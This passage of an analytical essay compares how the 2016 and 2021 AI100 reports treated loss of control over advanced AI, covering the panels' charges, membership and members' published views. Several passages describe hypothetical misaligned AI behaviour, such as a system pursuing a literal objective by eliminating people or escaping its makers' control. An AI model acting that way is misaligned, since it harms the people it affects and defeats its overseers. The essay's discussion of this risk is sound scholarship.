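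The 2021 report also didn't mention any danger from general AI in that answer. It described research on *intrinsic motivation*, in which engineers reward a system for exploring new territory, whatever the task. The 2016 panel had found it reassuring that no machine had self-sustaining long-term goals. Intrinsic motivation isn't a long-term goal, but it makes a system less dependent on a person to set each task, so a reader of both reports might have expected the second to discuss the connection.

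The panel's attitude to autonomy is also unclear. In the report's *Conclusions* (2021), it told researchers to recognise that "complete autonomy is not the eventual goal for AI systems". But one of its inspiring problems is the *AI Scientist* challenge, to develop systems by 2050 that do autonomous research, choose their own research goals and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Such a system might not count as *completely* autonomous, but it would be far more capable than anything that existed in 2021, and the panel did not discuss how people would supervise it.

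### Public fears and government action

The 2021 panel was still impatient with frightening stories, as its answer on public opinion shows. The panel wrote that public understanding had started to move beyond "Terminator and robot overlord fears", and that worries about discrimination, inequality and jobs were overtaking them for many people. It cited two surveys in that answer to show how attitudes differ by region, sex and education, but none to support its claim of a shift.

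The 2016 panel had feared that such stories would cause alarm and delay useful technology. The 2021 panel gave a new reason for objecting to them, which was that talk of a battle for dominance between people and AI makes the future seem out of human hands. As an example, it cited an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that AI was clearly going to win. The panel argued that such talk hides the role of the people who build and deploy AI, making it harder to hold them responsible.

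That is a reasonable objection to fatalism, but not to the argument for concern. Bostrom and Russell both think people decide what to build, and they want people to decide carefully because some decisions may be hard to reverse. The panel came close to treating a warning about loss of control as a claim that people are already helpless.

On government, the panel reported that over 60 countries had begun national AI initiatives since 2016 but that few had moved to regulate AI as such. It summed up the difficulty as "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly", and it suggested several remedies:

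- assessments of an algorithm's likely impact before anyone deploys it, on the model of environmental impact assessments
- regulation that concentrates on the riskiest uses and leaves the others fairly free
- trials in simulated as well as real environments, and certification by third parties
- private companies that governments would hire to act as regulators

Governments could apply most of these to very capable systems too, but the 2021 panel didn't suggest it. The panel also proposed no research on control and no signs of general AI for officials to watch for. The 2016 panel had called regulating AI in general misguided. The 2021 panel was less sure. It thought that rules across industries on particular matters, such as the use of data, might be more consistent, but that it was too early to work them out.

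The same answer does discuss human control, in a case study of lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The United Nations had been debating them since 2013. Many smaller countries wanted a ban, while the United States, Russia and NATO countries mostly argued that the laws of war already covered such weapons. The first panel had left out military uses, so in this respect the second dealt with graver dangers. But the case study is about what soldiers choose to delegate to a weapon, not about machines that people can no longer correct.

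In its answer on universities and industry, the panel also wrote that closer ties between the two might draw researchers away from longer-term problems and from questions that are awkward for companies. It did not mention safety research as an example, though much of that work seems to be both long-term and awkward for companies.

### What the panel said about the first report

According to the AI100 committee's preface, the Standing Committee had asked the panel to reflect on the 2016 report and show what had changed. The panel did so by adding notes to the online text of that report. It also summarised the main comparisons in an appendix. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa, Berger and colleagues, 2021), as the appendix is titled, discussed two large differences.

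The 2021 report differed from the 2016 report in two ways. First, it discussed the talk of an "AI race" between countries and the effect of military money on research. Second, it treated harm differently. The 2016 panel had usually balanced a possible harm with a better future that people could reach "through careful deployment". By 2021, Littman and colleagues wrote, many of those harms were "no longer hypothetical" and were not merely technical problems.

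The summary does not mention the 2016 finding that AI is no imminent threat to humankind. The two reports don't strictly contradict each other on this point, because a danger can be far off and still become more concerning as systems improve. The 2016 sentence on superhuman robots is harder to reconcile with the 2021 report, and the summary doesn't mention it either.

The 2021 panel noted that predictions of rapid progress on fully driverless cars, made about five years earlier, had not come true because the work proved harder and more expensive than expected.

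### Whether present harms belonged first

The 2021 panel named loss of control in the second sentence of its answer on dangers, called it a growing concern and cited people who work on it. But it did not describe how people might lose control, how likely this was or when it might happen, and it made no specific recommendations. Oren Etzioni, who had been on the first panel, praised the new report for avoiding sensationalism, according to the trade publication ActuIA.

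The evidence available in 2021 made a good case for putting present harms first. The Standing Committee had asked about *pressing* dangers, and the panel wrote in its ninth answer that it was considering the near term. There were named cases of present harms, and some of the harms had been measured. Nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped its makers' control in a way that did serious damage.

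The technology did not seem close to it either. The best language models wrote convincing passages but often broke down in long texts and conversations, and most kinds of robot were still in the laboratory. Bias was also already harming people, and audits, better data and clearer legal rights could reduce that harm. Some of that work might also help later, as White House officials had argued in 2016.

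But a problem can also be pressing because it takes a long time to solve. If research on control needs twenty years and general AI is thirty years away, people have ten years to start. If general AI is only fifteen years away, they are already late. The panel estimated neither period. Comparing a certain, moderate harm with an uncertain, enormous one also requires some idea of how likely the second is, which good documentation of the first doesn't provide.

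Two of the report's findings might have made the panel less willing to wait. Harms that people called hypothetical in 2016 were real five years later, which is a reason to look early at the next hypothetical harm. The report also cited research in which language models improved steadily as engineers made them larger and gave them more data. The panel doubted that larger models and more data would be enough for major advances, and it thought the dominance of deep learning, the method behind those models, might be ending. Its relaxed view of general AI depended a good deal on that technical judgement, which later events soon tested.

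In 2014, Horvitz put roughly this question to future panels: does control become more difficult as systems become more capable, and if so, what should people do beforehand? The 2021 panel implied that the stakes rise with capability, but it didn't say whether control becomes harder or how to prepare.

Putting techno-solutionism first is easier to defend than this omission. The panel gave disinformation its own heading and 130 words. With the same space for loss of control, it could have explained the off-switch problem and admitted that its members disagreed about the odds, if they did, without changing the order of the answer.

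The 2021 panel wrote less about the danger than the 2016 panel did. The 2016 panel wrote about 130 words on whether AI threatens humankind, and more on the harm that fear might do, while the 2021 panel wrote 51 words on losing control. The two panels differed more in what they said than in how much they wrote.

| | 2016 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about long-term risk | AI is no imminent threat to humankind. Machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely in the near future. Superhuman robots are probably impossible. | The consequences of losing meaningful control become more concerning as AI grows more capable and society relies on it more. General AI is still far off. |
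| Sentences on the danger itself | About six, in three places | Two, in one place |
| Position in the report | Executive summary and overview only | Opening paragraph of the answer on dangers, but not its summary |
| Sources cited for it | None | Two: Christian's *The Alignment Problem* and a progress report from Russell's centre at Berkeley |
| Time frame | "Imminent" and "near future", in a report that looks ahead to 2030 | None for loss of control or general AI. The answer on dangers concerns the near term. |
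| View of public fears | Scare-mongering could turn people against useful technology. | The public is moving beyond fears of robot overlords. Talk of a battle with AI hides human responsibility. |
| Recommended action on long-term risk | None, apart from avoiding scare-mongering | None specific to control. The panel mentioned research on better objectives and told researchers that complete autonomy is not the goal. |

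## Who set the questions, and how were the answers written?

The Standing Committee gave the two panels very different tasks. In 2015 it chose a theme, life in a North American city in 2030, and let the panel divide it up. For the second report it wrote a list of questions, including one about the dangers of AI. These tasks explain part of the difference between the two reports, but less than a reader might expect, because both panels could have discussed long-term risk more than they did.

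### What the 2016 charge left out

The committee's seven members completed the first charge in August 2015. In *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel*, Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015) expected that by 2030 AI would significantly affect work, transport, healthcare, the environment, public safety, government and even how people see themselves. They wanted the panel to identify possible advances over the next 15 years and how these would influence daily life, and to help shape the outcome for the better.

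According to Grosz and Stone's 2018 retrospective, the committee also asked the panel to specify the scientific, engineering, policy and legal work needed to achieve the advances, and to consider the design, ethical and policy challenges those advances would raise. So the committee was interested in problems, but mainly in those that accompany useful products.

The committee considered having the panel survey the subfields of AI one by one, or examine a single technology, such as machine learning, or a single area of application, such as healthcare. It preferred a broader theme because the uses of AI affect one another, and it chose cities because many of those uses will affect the same people there. It limited the study to North America because cities around the world differ too much for the panel to cover in the time it had. None of the reasons Grosz and Stone gave concerns long-term risk,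 and the committee seems to have wanted a subject that seventeen people could manage in a year.

The choice still affected how the panel treated long-term risk, mainly because of the 2030 date, which was about 14 years away when the panel published its report in September 2016. Someone who worried about superintelligence arriving in the second half of the century could have accepted the charge without objection, but that worry fell outside its scope.

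The setting narrowed the subject further. A typical city has traffic, hospitals, schools and police, but it doesn't have a laboratory that builds the most capable AI systems or compete with other countries for military advantage. In the preface to the 2016 report, the committee explained that it had left out military uses because of the focus on cities. It had been considering them until shortly before. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz's slides for the IJCAI conference in July 2015, listed "public safety and defense" among the possible domains for a study.

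The panel then chose the eight domains that became chapters. Five (transport, healthcare, education, work and public safety) resemble items on Grosz's list, and the panel added home robots, low-resource communities and entertainment. It gave no separate chapters to the environment or government, which the committee had mentioned in the charge, or to loss of control, which isn't a sector of city life. A system that people could no longer correct might cause trouble in any or all of the eight domains, so a chapter about one domain is an awkward place to discuss it.

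But the charge did not entirely rule out the subject. The committee wrote in it that "surprises are also likely", including abilities in AI systems that nobody had anticipated. The panel could have responded by asking what might go wrong after a sudden advance. It could also have recommended research on control as one of the actions that would improve the outcome, since people can do such research before 2030 even if the danger comes later. A page or so on control would have fitted in the report's part on research trends or its part on policy, neither of which is tied to a domain.

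Grosz's slides also give some idea of how the committee saw the matter while it was designing the charge. She listed all eighteen topics from the framing memo, including loss of control, and gave six of them their own slides. One of the six was the safety of autonomous systems, where she asked how to ensure that a system behaves properly in situations its designers had not foreseen. Loss of control did not get its own slide and otherwise came up only under communication with the public, in Horvitz's question about the effects of *anxiety* over it.

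At the end of the talk, however, Grosz gave the audience an exercise in which one group had to think of a damaging or even catastrophic outcome of deployed AI systems, and of ways the field could make it less likely. She had written on an earlier slide that the field must pay attention to rising concerns about superintelligence, and that AI researchers disagreed about loss of control. The slides are weak evidence of the committee's priorities because they don't include what she said aloud. But they do show that she, as the committee's chair, knew about the disagreement a year before the panel published a report that left it out.

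### Why the first panel commented on the threat at all

The panel announced that it had found no cause for concern about AI as a threat to humankind, though its charge did not require it to judge the question. The committee had left out military uses, adding that it did not mean to minimise their importance. The panel could have written a similar sentence about systems that might exist after 2030, which would have been accurate and uncontroversial.

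The most likely explanation is the intended audience. The committee named the general public first among four intended audiences and promised it an accurate picture of AI. On the day of publication, Stone told Stanford News, in *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* (2016), that "most of what is known about AI comes from science fiction books and movies". Grosz told the same reporter that openness about how engineers design and deploy AI would "avert unjustified fear and suspicion". The panel also used the words "fear and suspicion" in its executive summary.

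Many readers will already have killer robots in mind, so a panel that wants to correct the public's picture of AI more or less has to mention them. This explains why the 2016 panel contrasted its finding with films and the popular press, but not why it ignored Bostrom and Russell's version of the argument, which many of the same readers could have read about in newspapers since 2014.

Horvitz, who had helped write the charge, also thought that audiences would want to hear about the threat. He put the threat before every other finding in a presentation that December, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'". He quoted the sentences about an imminent threat and about machines with long-term goals, but left out the remark that superhuman robots are probably not even possible.

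Nobody involved has explained in print who proposed these sentences or when they were added to the draft. The committee may have asked for them, or the panel may have added them on its own. Either way, the charge can't explain the remark about superhuman robots, because the panel had to look only as far as 2030 and didn't need to judge what machines could ever become.

### The criticism that AI100 answered

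Grosz and Stone accepted one criticism of the first report, that its panel was less varied in fields and countries than it should have been, which they attributed to the short schedule. They wrote that the committee had since recruited more members from the social sciences and humanities and was designing a more inclusive way to plan and write the next report.

They did not address Tegmark's complaint about unforeseen advances or discuss loss of control. They wrote that the media often mention general intelligence and that it is much further from realisation than specialised AI. They also stood by the panel's neglect of extreme positions. In their view, then, the first report drew on too narrow a group of people but focused on the right subjects.

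The committee tried to correct the fault it had acknowledged. By 2021 it had grown from seven members to thirteen, including the sociologist Judy Wajcman, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the philosopher Patrick Lin. It also commissioned two workshops, which it chose from more than 100 proposals by researchers around the world. AI100 describes the workshops as a response to feedback on the first report.

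The first, "Prediction in Practice", took place over two days in June 2019 at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York. AI100 and the MacArthur Foundation supported it. The participants studied how public bodies use software to predict what people will do or what will happen to them. Their cases were pretrial detention, how child protection services screen families, an algorithm that proposed new school start times, and the prediction of dangerous infections in hospitals. They concluded that such systems need outside regulation. They also suggested giving them expiry dates, since a program trained on old data gets worse as society changes.

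The summary in AI100's *Workshop Questions and Responses* (2021) adds that the success of a predictive system depends greatly on how officials fit it into the institution that uses it. Even an accurate prediction may do harm if a judge or social worker misunderstands it.

The other workshop, "Coding Caring", was about machines that help care for people, such as companion robots for patients with dementia. Its participants thought care is more than a set of tasks, and that technology should support human carers but not replace them. According to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021), the two workshops brought academics together with carers, start-ups and other practitioners. Some participants had built AI applications for high-stakes decisions and could describe what it was like to keep them running.

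Both workshops were therefore about technology that people were already using or about to use. This was a sensible answer to the criticism, because sociologists and carers know things about an existing system that its programmers may not, and they have less of an advantage when the system doesn't exist yet. AI100 names only the two successful proposals in its preface, so it is unclear whether any of the others concerned the control of more capable systems.

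The committee used the workshops' findings when it wrote the second charge. AI100 dates this charge to the summer of 2019 but labels the document "2020 Charge", and the panel did not start work until the autumn of 2020. The charge was titled "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions". The committee said it was interested in uses of AI that affect people in a critical and personal way, such as loan approvals, criminal sentencing, healthcare and emotional care.

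Three of those four examples (sentencing, loans and medicine) reappear in the panel's answer on dangers and take up much of it. The panel's own interests may partly explain the overlap, since Karen Levy, who had helped to organise the workshop on prediction, and Morgan Currie, who had helped with the one on care, both joined the panel. Even so, the documented steps AI100 took in response to its critics, from the new committee members to the workshops and the title of the charge, all led it towards the harms of existing systems and none towards loss of control.

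### The fourteen questions of 2021

The committee also wanted to make the reports easier to compare. Horvitz had remarked that it takes at least two points to define a line, and the 2021 report would be the second. The committee therefore suggested twelve questions that later panels could answer again, as the 2026 panel did. It added two questions from the workshops, and the 2021 panel answered all fourteen.

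| No. | Question, in brief | Origin | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which pictures show important progress in AI and its influences? | Standing | Pictures only |
| 2 | What are the most important advances? | Standing | 6 |
| 3 | What are the most inspiring open challenges? | Standing | 6 |
| 4 | How much better do researchers understand human intelligence? | Standing | 5 |
| 5 | What are the prospects for more general AI? | Standing | 4 |
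| 6 | How has public feeling about AI changed, and how should experts inform the public? | Standing | 4 |
| 7 | How should governments ensure responsible development and use? | Standing | 6 |
| 8 | What should universities and industry each do? | Standing | 5 |
| 9 | What are the most promising opportunities? | Standing | 5 |
| 10 | What are the most pressing dangers? | Standing | 3 |
| 11 | How has AI affected social and economic relationships? | Standing | 4 |
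| 12 | Does it work in the long run to build human ways of thinking into AI? | Standing | 3 |
| 13 | How do public bodies make high-stakes predictions with AI, and what should policymakers consider? | Workshop on prediction | 6 |
| 14 | What are the main challenges and opportunities in using AI to care for people? | Workshop on care | 2 |

The 2016 panel could have carried out its charge without making any general statement about the dangers of AI. The tenth question required the 2021 panel to make one, and later panels would face the same question. Asking it was probably the most useful thing the committee did for anyone who wants to follow expert opinion on long-term risk, because if a panel leaves loss of control out of its list of dangers, readers can see that it chose to do so.

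However, the question did not require the panel to mention loss of control. The panel could have answered with only bias, disinformation and bad medicine, and few readers would have called that evasive. It chose to include the two sentences on loss of control in the full answer, though its own summary of the answer leaves them out.

The wording "most pressing" made a short treatment of long-term risk likely. People usually call a problem pressing if they have to deal with it soon, so a panel looking for pressing dangers will naturally start with harms already documented. If the committee had asked for the *gravest* dangers, the panel would have had to consider severity as well as urgency. It would then have been hard to leave out extinction, if only because the panel would have needed to explain why it was too unlikely to include.

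The committee asked for the most *promising* opportunities, and an opportunity can be promising because of what it may become in twenty years. With this wording, the committee invited the panel to judge opportunities by their potential and dangers by their urgency. But the panel also concentrated on the near term in its answer about opportunities, so the wording cannot have been the only influence.

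Long-term risk was also split between two questions. The fifth was only about the prospects for more general AI, and the tenth was about dangers, but mainly present ones. None of the twelve standing questions repeats what Horvitz asked about loss of control in the framing memo. The panel could have connected general AI with danger in either answer. There is no evidence that the committee left the gap on purpose, and some subjects were bound to be split up among fourteen questions, most of them very broad.

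Judging by the lengths of the answers, the committee's preparation seems to have had most effect on the workshop question about prediction. The panel gave it about six pages, twice as many as it gave all the pressing dangers together. Workshop participants had already collected the cases and worked out the lessons. Nobody had organised a workshop on loss of control, so a panellist who wanted to write about it at length would have had to start from the research literature.

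Littman's aim for the report also favoured the present. He imagined the AI100 reports together on a shelf one day, and told The Brown Daily Herald that he wanted his to be a time capsule that would "accurately capture the snapshot of what is on people's minds right now" (*AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, 2021). That is a sensible aim for a study that will run for a century, but a faithful record of what worried people in 2021 may give little space to a danger that few of them were thinking about, however serious.

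### How the panels drafted their reports

The first panel began in the autumn of 2015 with online brainstorming sessions to identify the parts of city life that AI was most likely to affect. Its members drafted the sections of the report in one day at the AAAI conference in February 2016, then revised them several times before meeting in July to discuss the main messages. Grosz and Stone place the July meeting at the 2017 IJCAI conference, which must be a mistake because the report came out in September 2016.

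The finished report was 28,000 words long, according to Stanford News. Grosz and Stone did not say who wrote which sections, and the panel signed the whole report together. An outside editor, Kerry Tremain, worked on the text during what the panel called an "extensive editing and polishing process". The panel mentioned no outside reviewers in the acknowledgments and did not record whether any expert on the control of advanced AI read the draft.

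The second panel had about a year, from the autumn of 2020 to September 2021, and its members never met in person because of the pandemic. The science writer Hillary Rosner helped with the writing and editing, as did Philip Higgs and Stephen Miller. The panel also thanked 22 outside colleagues for advice on technical issues, such as AI in healthcare, but did not describe this as a formal review of the whole report. Like the first panel, its seventeen members signed the report together, without saying who wrote each answer.

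The Standing Committee wrote the questions for both panels and also had a say in how they worded their answers. The 2016 panel thanked it for "valuable input", and the 2021 panel thanked it for detailed comments on everything from tone to individual words. The 2021 panel had to comment on the 2016 report, and the committee reading its drafts included two members of the 2016 panel, Erik Brynjolfsson and Stone, who was now the committee's chair.

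This need not have affected what the panel wrote about risk. The second panel was willing to depart from the first on present harms. But the exact wording of either report may not reflect only the judgement of its seventeen experts. This matters most for the 2021 report's two sentences on losing meaningful control, because their interpretation depends heavily on phrasing. Neither AI100 nor the panel has published drafts that would show whether those sentences were once longer, shorter or stronger.

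### What happened to disagreement

There was some disagreement between the 2016 panel and the Standing Committee. The panel praised Grosz for "mediating between two large, very passionate committees", but did not say what they had been passionate about. Grosz and Stone do not mention the mediation in their retrospective, written two years later.

The members of the second panel were a little more open about their disagreements. In their acknowledgments they wrote of "not-uncommon differences of opinion", which they thought inevitable in a group that AI100 had deliberately made diverse, and they credited Stone with negotiating clever solutions. Littman told The Brown Daily Herald that there had been less conflict than expected. Both accounts can be true, since a panel of lawyers, engineers, economists and philosophers would have expected a lot of conflict.

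Littman named one particularly controversial subject, which was whether AI could be a beneficial tool for armed forces or whether governments should ban it. The panel had outspoken advocates on each side, and he said they found common ground. In the passage the newspaper quoted from the report, the panel wrote that greater military use "appears inevitable" in training, logistics and surveillance, and that governments will have to work hard to acquire the expertise to make it safe. People on either side of the debate over a ban could agree to that passage, so it doesn't show how far apart the panelists had been.

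Neither report contains a vote, a signed dissent or a range of members' estimates. The first panel described its opposition to regulating AI in general as a consensus. On the threat to humankind, it wrote only that "the Study Panel found" no cause for concern. This wording implies agreement, but it doesn't show whether all seventeen members had considered the question or most had simply accepted the sentence. In the second report's preface, the committee said the panel had "reconciled and juxtaposed" different perspectives. The case study of autonomous weapons contains something like juxtaposition, since it sets out governments' opposing positions, but the passage on loss of control has nothing similar.

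Nobody who took part in either panel has publicly described a disagreement on it about long-term risk. The members may have agreed, argued and compromised, or hardly discussed the subject, and what they published is consistent with all three. The 2016 panel could have been clearer in very little space by asking each member whether superhuman machines were possible in principle and printing the count. Readers would then know whether all seventeen members held the view in the sentence on page 6 or only nine did.

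## Who sat on the panels, and what had they said about long-term risk?

Neither panel published votes or dissents, so the best available evidence of members' opinions is their backgrounds and earlier writing. The 2021 panel covered many more disciplines than the 2016 panel, but its members' known views on long-term risk were only a little more varied. In both years, most members who had written about superintelligence were sceptics, a few others had ties to safety research, and nobody worked mainly on the safety of advanced AI.

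### Who chose the members

The Standing Committee recruited Peter Stone to chair the first panel. Grosz and Stone recall that he and the committee then chose the other sixteen members. Six of the committee's seven members worked in or near computer science, including Russ Altman, whom The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* describes as a professor of bioengineering, genetics, medicine and computer science. The seventh was Deirdre Mulligan, a lawyer. She works with technologists on privacy and other democratic values, according to domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015).

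The organisers were in a hurry, and they chose many people they already knew. Ece Kamar had done her doctorate under Grosz, Kevin Leyton-Brown under Yoav Shoham, and Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan under Stone. Five of the seventeen members (Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe) had been on the AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose interim report recorded overall scepticism about loss of control. None of this was improper, since AI was still a fairly small field and prominent researchers have many former students, but it isn't a good way to find people who disagree with the organisers.

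By the time of the second panel, the committee was larger and included more social scientists. It again chose the chair and then helped him choose the other panel members. Stone told The Brown Daily Herald that Michael Littman had been the committee's first choice for chair, partly because he could reach the public and reconcile different views.

Some members of the second panel still had personal ties to AI100 or to people involved in it. Karen Levy and Morgan Currie had helped organise AI100's workshops, and Terah Lyons sat on the steering committee of its offshoot, the AI Index. Craig Boutilier had been at the Asilomar meeting in 2009, and Julie Shah had been on the first panel. Hiroaki Kitano was chief executive of Sony AI, where Stone also worked.

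Some members of the 2021 committee had firsthand knowledge of AI safety research. Vincent Conitzer and Percy Liang had received grants for it from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Erik Brynjolfsson had been one of the institute's scientific advisers. The committee could therefore have found a safety specialist easily enough if it had wanted one. Eric Horvitz, who had put loss of control on AI100's agenda, left the committee in 2019, the year before the panel began work.

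### The panels by discipline and employer

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published only names and employers for its first panel, so the classification below also uses those members' published work. It published short biographies for the second panel. Each person is listed once by discipline and once by employer.

| | 2016 panel | 2021 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, AI and robotics | 13: Brooks, Etzioni, Hager, Hirschberg, Kalyanakrishnan, Kamar, Kraus, Leyton-Brown, Parkes, Shah, Stone, Tambe, Teller | 8: Boutilier, Doshi-Velez, Isbell, Kitano, Littman, Mitchell, Shah, Walsh |
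| Law | 1: Calo | 2: Ajunwa, Hadfield |
| Social science | 2: Brynjolfsson, Saxenian | 5: Berger, Currie, Horowitz, Levy, Sloman |
| Philosophy | 0 | 1: Vallor |
| Other | 1: Press (computational biology) | 1: Lyons (technology policy) |
| Employed by a university | 13 | 12 |
| Employed by a company | 3: Brooks (Rethink Robotics), Kamar (Microsoft Research), Teller (X) | 3: Berger (LinkedIn), Boutilier (Google), Kitano (Sony) |
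| Employed by a non-profit research institute | 1: Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI) | 1: Mitchell (Santa Fe Institute) |
| No employer listed | 0 | 1: Lyons |

Some of these placements are debatable. Three members of the second panel, Ifeoma Ajunwa, Gillian Hadfield and Levy, have both a law degree and a doctorate in a social science. Some company staff had also worked at universities. Rodney Brooks directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory until 2007, according to the National Academies' *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2016), and Boutilier spent 24 years in academia before joining Google.

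Even so, the share of computer scientists and roboticists clearly fell, from about three-quarters of the first panel to just under half of the second. This fits Littman's estimate that around half of his panel were experts on social issues. Three members of each panel worked for companies, so a smaller role for industry can't explain why the second panel wrote more about harm.

The panel became only slightly more international. Fourteen of the 2016 members worked in the United States, and the others in Canada, India and Israel. In 2021 twelve worked in the United States, two in Britain, and one each in Australia, Canada and Japan. Critics of the first report had complained about the panel's mix of countries and disciplines, and the committee did much more to change the mix of disciplines.

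### Were all seventeen "deeply rooted in AI research"?

In an abstract dated October 2022, AI100 described each of the 2021 authors as "deeply rooted in AI research". That description is true of the eight computer scientists and defensible for people such as Levy and Hadfield, who had spent years studying how algorithms affect people and how machines might follow social norms. But it overstates the AI background of Guy Berger, an economist who analysed hiring and migration with LinkedIn's data, and Steven Sloman, a psychologist who studies how people reason.

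In the preface to the 2021 report, AI100 describes the members more carefully, as people whose main professional activity is to create AI algorithms "or study their influence on society". Etzioni was more accurate still when he told GeekWire that the authors were top experts "both inside and outside of the field".

AI100 had good reason to want outsiders for questions about existing systems. But neither a sociologist of courts nor a specialist in speech recognition is trained to judge whether people could keep control of a machine much more capable than themselves. Judging the panels on long-term risk therefore requires looking at what individual members had studied and said.

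### What the 2016 members had said

Brooks was the clearest sceptic. In his November 2014 essay, he called worry about malevolent AI a mistake and wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. He thought such systems would be useful tools.

Brooks's earlier writing makes the sentence about superhuman robots on page 6 of the 2016 report even harder to explain. In *I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he argued that people are machines. He expected engineers eventually to create artificial intelligences with a consciousness much like ours, though he strongly suspected this wouldn't happen before 2030. "The singularity will be a period, not an event," he wrote. The panel's best-known sceptic had based his case on the pace of progress and how gradual it would be. Superhuman machines might still be impossible even if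 human-like ones are not, but Brooks didn't argue for such a limit in the article.

Etzioni made a different argument in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (December 2014). He wrote that the popular dystopian vision of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". In his view, a highly intelligent program needn't have goals or a will of its own, and people can decide how much autonomy to give it. This is close to the panel's remark that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent.

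Etzioni's distinction is useful because a system that only answers questions is easier to contain than one that acts, but it doesn't rule out the danger. Companies have a reason to sell systems that act without supervision, and an engineer who gives a system a task has already given it some kind of goal. The distinction is reassuring only if people keep withholding autonomy from capable systems even when granting it would be profitable. Etzioni's poll of AI researchers came a few weeks after the 2016 report, so it is evidence about the debate that followed.

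Ryan Calo, the panel's only lawyer, had written mostly about robots and existing law. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) proposed a small federal agency to give the rest of government technical advice on robotics. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) discussed robots whose useful but unexpected behaviour might leave victims with no one to hold responsible. The panel's report has similar passages on expertise in government and on injuries that nobody could foresee. Calo's best-known statement on AI as an existential threat dates from 2017, after the report, so it isn't evidence of the views he brought to the panel.

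At least two members had links to the other side of the debate. Brynjolfsson, the economist, was already an adviser to the Future of Life Institute when he joined the panel. In 2015 the institute used money from Elon Musk to give Parkes a grant to study how the rules governing interactions between AI components could make the whole system behave well. These links show that both men thought the institute's work worth supporting or joining, but not that either agreed with Bostrom. Parkes also worked mainly on other subjects. The Frankfurt School's *David Parkes* lists his research interests as AI, machine learning and microeconomic theory.

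Astro Teller had imagined the danger in his novel *Exegesis* (1997), in which a program becomes conscious, escapes onto the internet and writes to the student who made it. He sat on the panel that complained about frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels. The novel's plot doesn't show what he expected to happen.

Greg Hager came closest to explaining why long-term risk was missing from the report. In a guest post for the Computing Community Consortium on the day the report came out, he wrote that the study might eventually have to address the harder implications of "future, more powerful AI technologies". This did not worry him, and he quoted Isaac Asimov's view that the answer to dangerous knowledge is to learn to handle it safely. His post suggests that at least one member saw the subject as a job for later panels, though the report contained no such remark.

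Horvitz, who sat on the committee that oversaw this panel and helped choose its members, had published a more exact account of the problem than anything in the panel's report. He had said in January 2015 that he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of AI. But that October, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, which he wrote with Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, described systems that do what people literally say instead of what they mean. Its example was a driverless car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, which might drive at 125 miles an hour. The panel could easily have used this version of the argument.

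### What the 2021 members had said

Littman, who chaired the second panel, had been as dismissive of long-term risk as anyone on the first. In January 2015 he wrote an opinion piece for Live Science, *"Rise of the Machines" Is Not a Likely Future*, in response to the alarm that followed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction", and predictions that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on us "simply not realistic".

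In the same article he listed dangers he did take seriously. Automated traders might crash the economy, and power grids might overreact to small fluctuations and cut off many people. He also worried that bias in universities and industry was keeping under-represented groups from helping to steer the technology. The 2021 report has recognisably the same order of priorities. Littman may have changed his mind about control in the six years between the two, or he may have thought the panel's two sentences were compatible with an article about machines that wake up and turn on people.

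Melanie Mitchell had answered the more careful version of the argument in *We Shouldn't Be Scared by "Superintelligent A.I."*, published in The New York Times in October 2019, shortly after Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* appeared. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to bring carbon dioxide back to its old level and decides that the best way is to get rid of people. Mitchell objected that a machine clever enough to do this would surely have the common sense to know that nobody wanted it. In her view, engineers can't increase a system's intelligence indefinitely while leaving its goals and values unchanged.

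Mitchell's objection is strongest against a machine that misunderstands its instructions. Russell's supporters can reply that a machine may understand what people meant and still follow the objective its makers gave it, as a lawyer may exploit a loophole knowing what the legislators intended. Who is right depends on whether a system that understands human values tends to act on them. Mitchell's broader view that human intelligence depends on the body and on common sense also appears in her April 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The panel's answer on general AI, which mentions coupling to the physical world, is close to this view.

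Toby Walsh was sceptical that machines would reach superintelligence by improving themselves without limit, and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gave six reasons to doubt it. One was that speed alone isn't intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Another was that each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. But Walsh expected machines to match people eventually. He named his 2018 book *2062* after the year by which AI researchers he surveyed gave machines a 50% chance of doing so.

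He had also campaigned about a much closer danger. His biography in the 2021 report mentions that he helped release an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He thought armies using fairly unintelligent machines were a more urgent problem than highly intelligent machines acting on their own.

Hadfield had worked directly on controlling capable systems. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), she and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared a badly specified objective with a contract that leaves things out. In their example, an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room without mentioning a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase because law and custom fill the gap in the contract, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

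The two authors thought that engineers would never write a complete objective, just as lawyers never write a complete contract, and that machines would need some way to learn what a community takes for granted. They drew on the economists Holmström and Milgrom, whom the panel later cited in its answer on inspiring problems. Hadfield also advised OpenAI on policy, which her biography in the report doesn't mention. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI, and the panel suggested something very similar.

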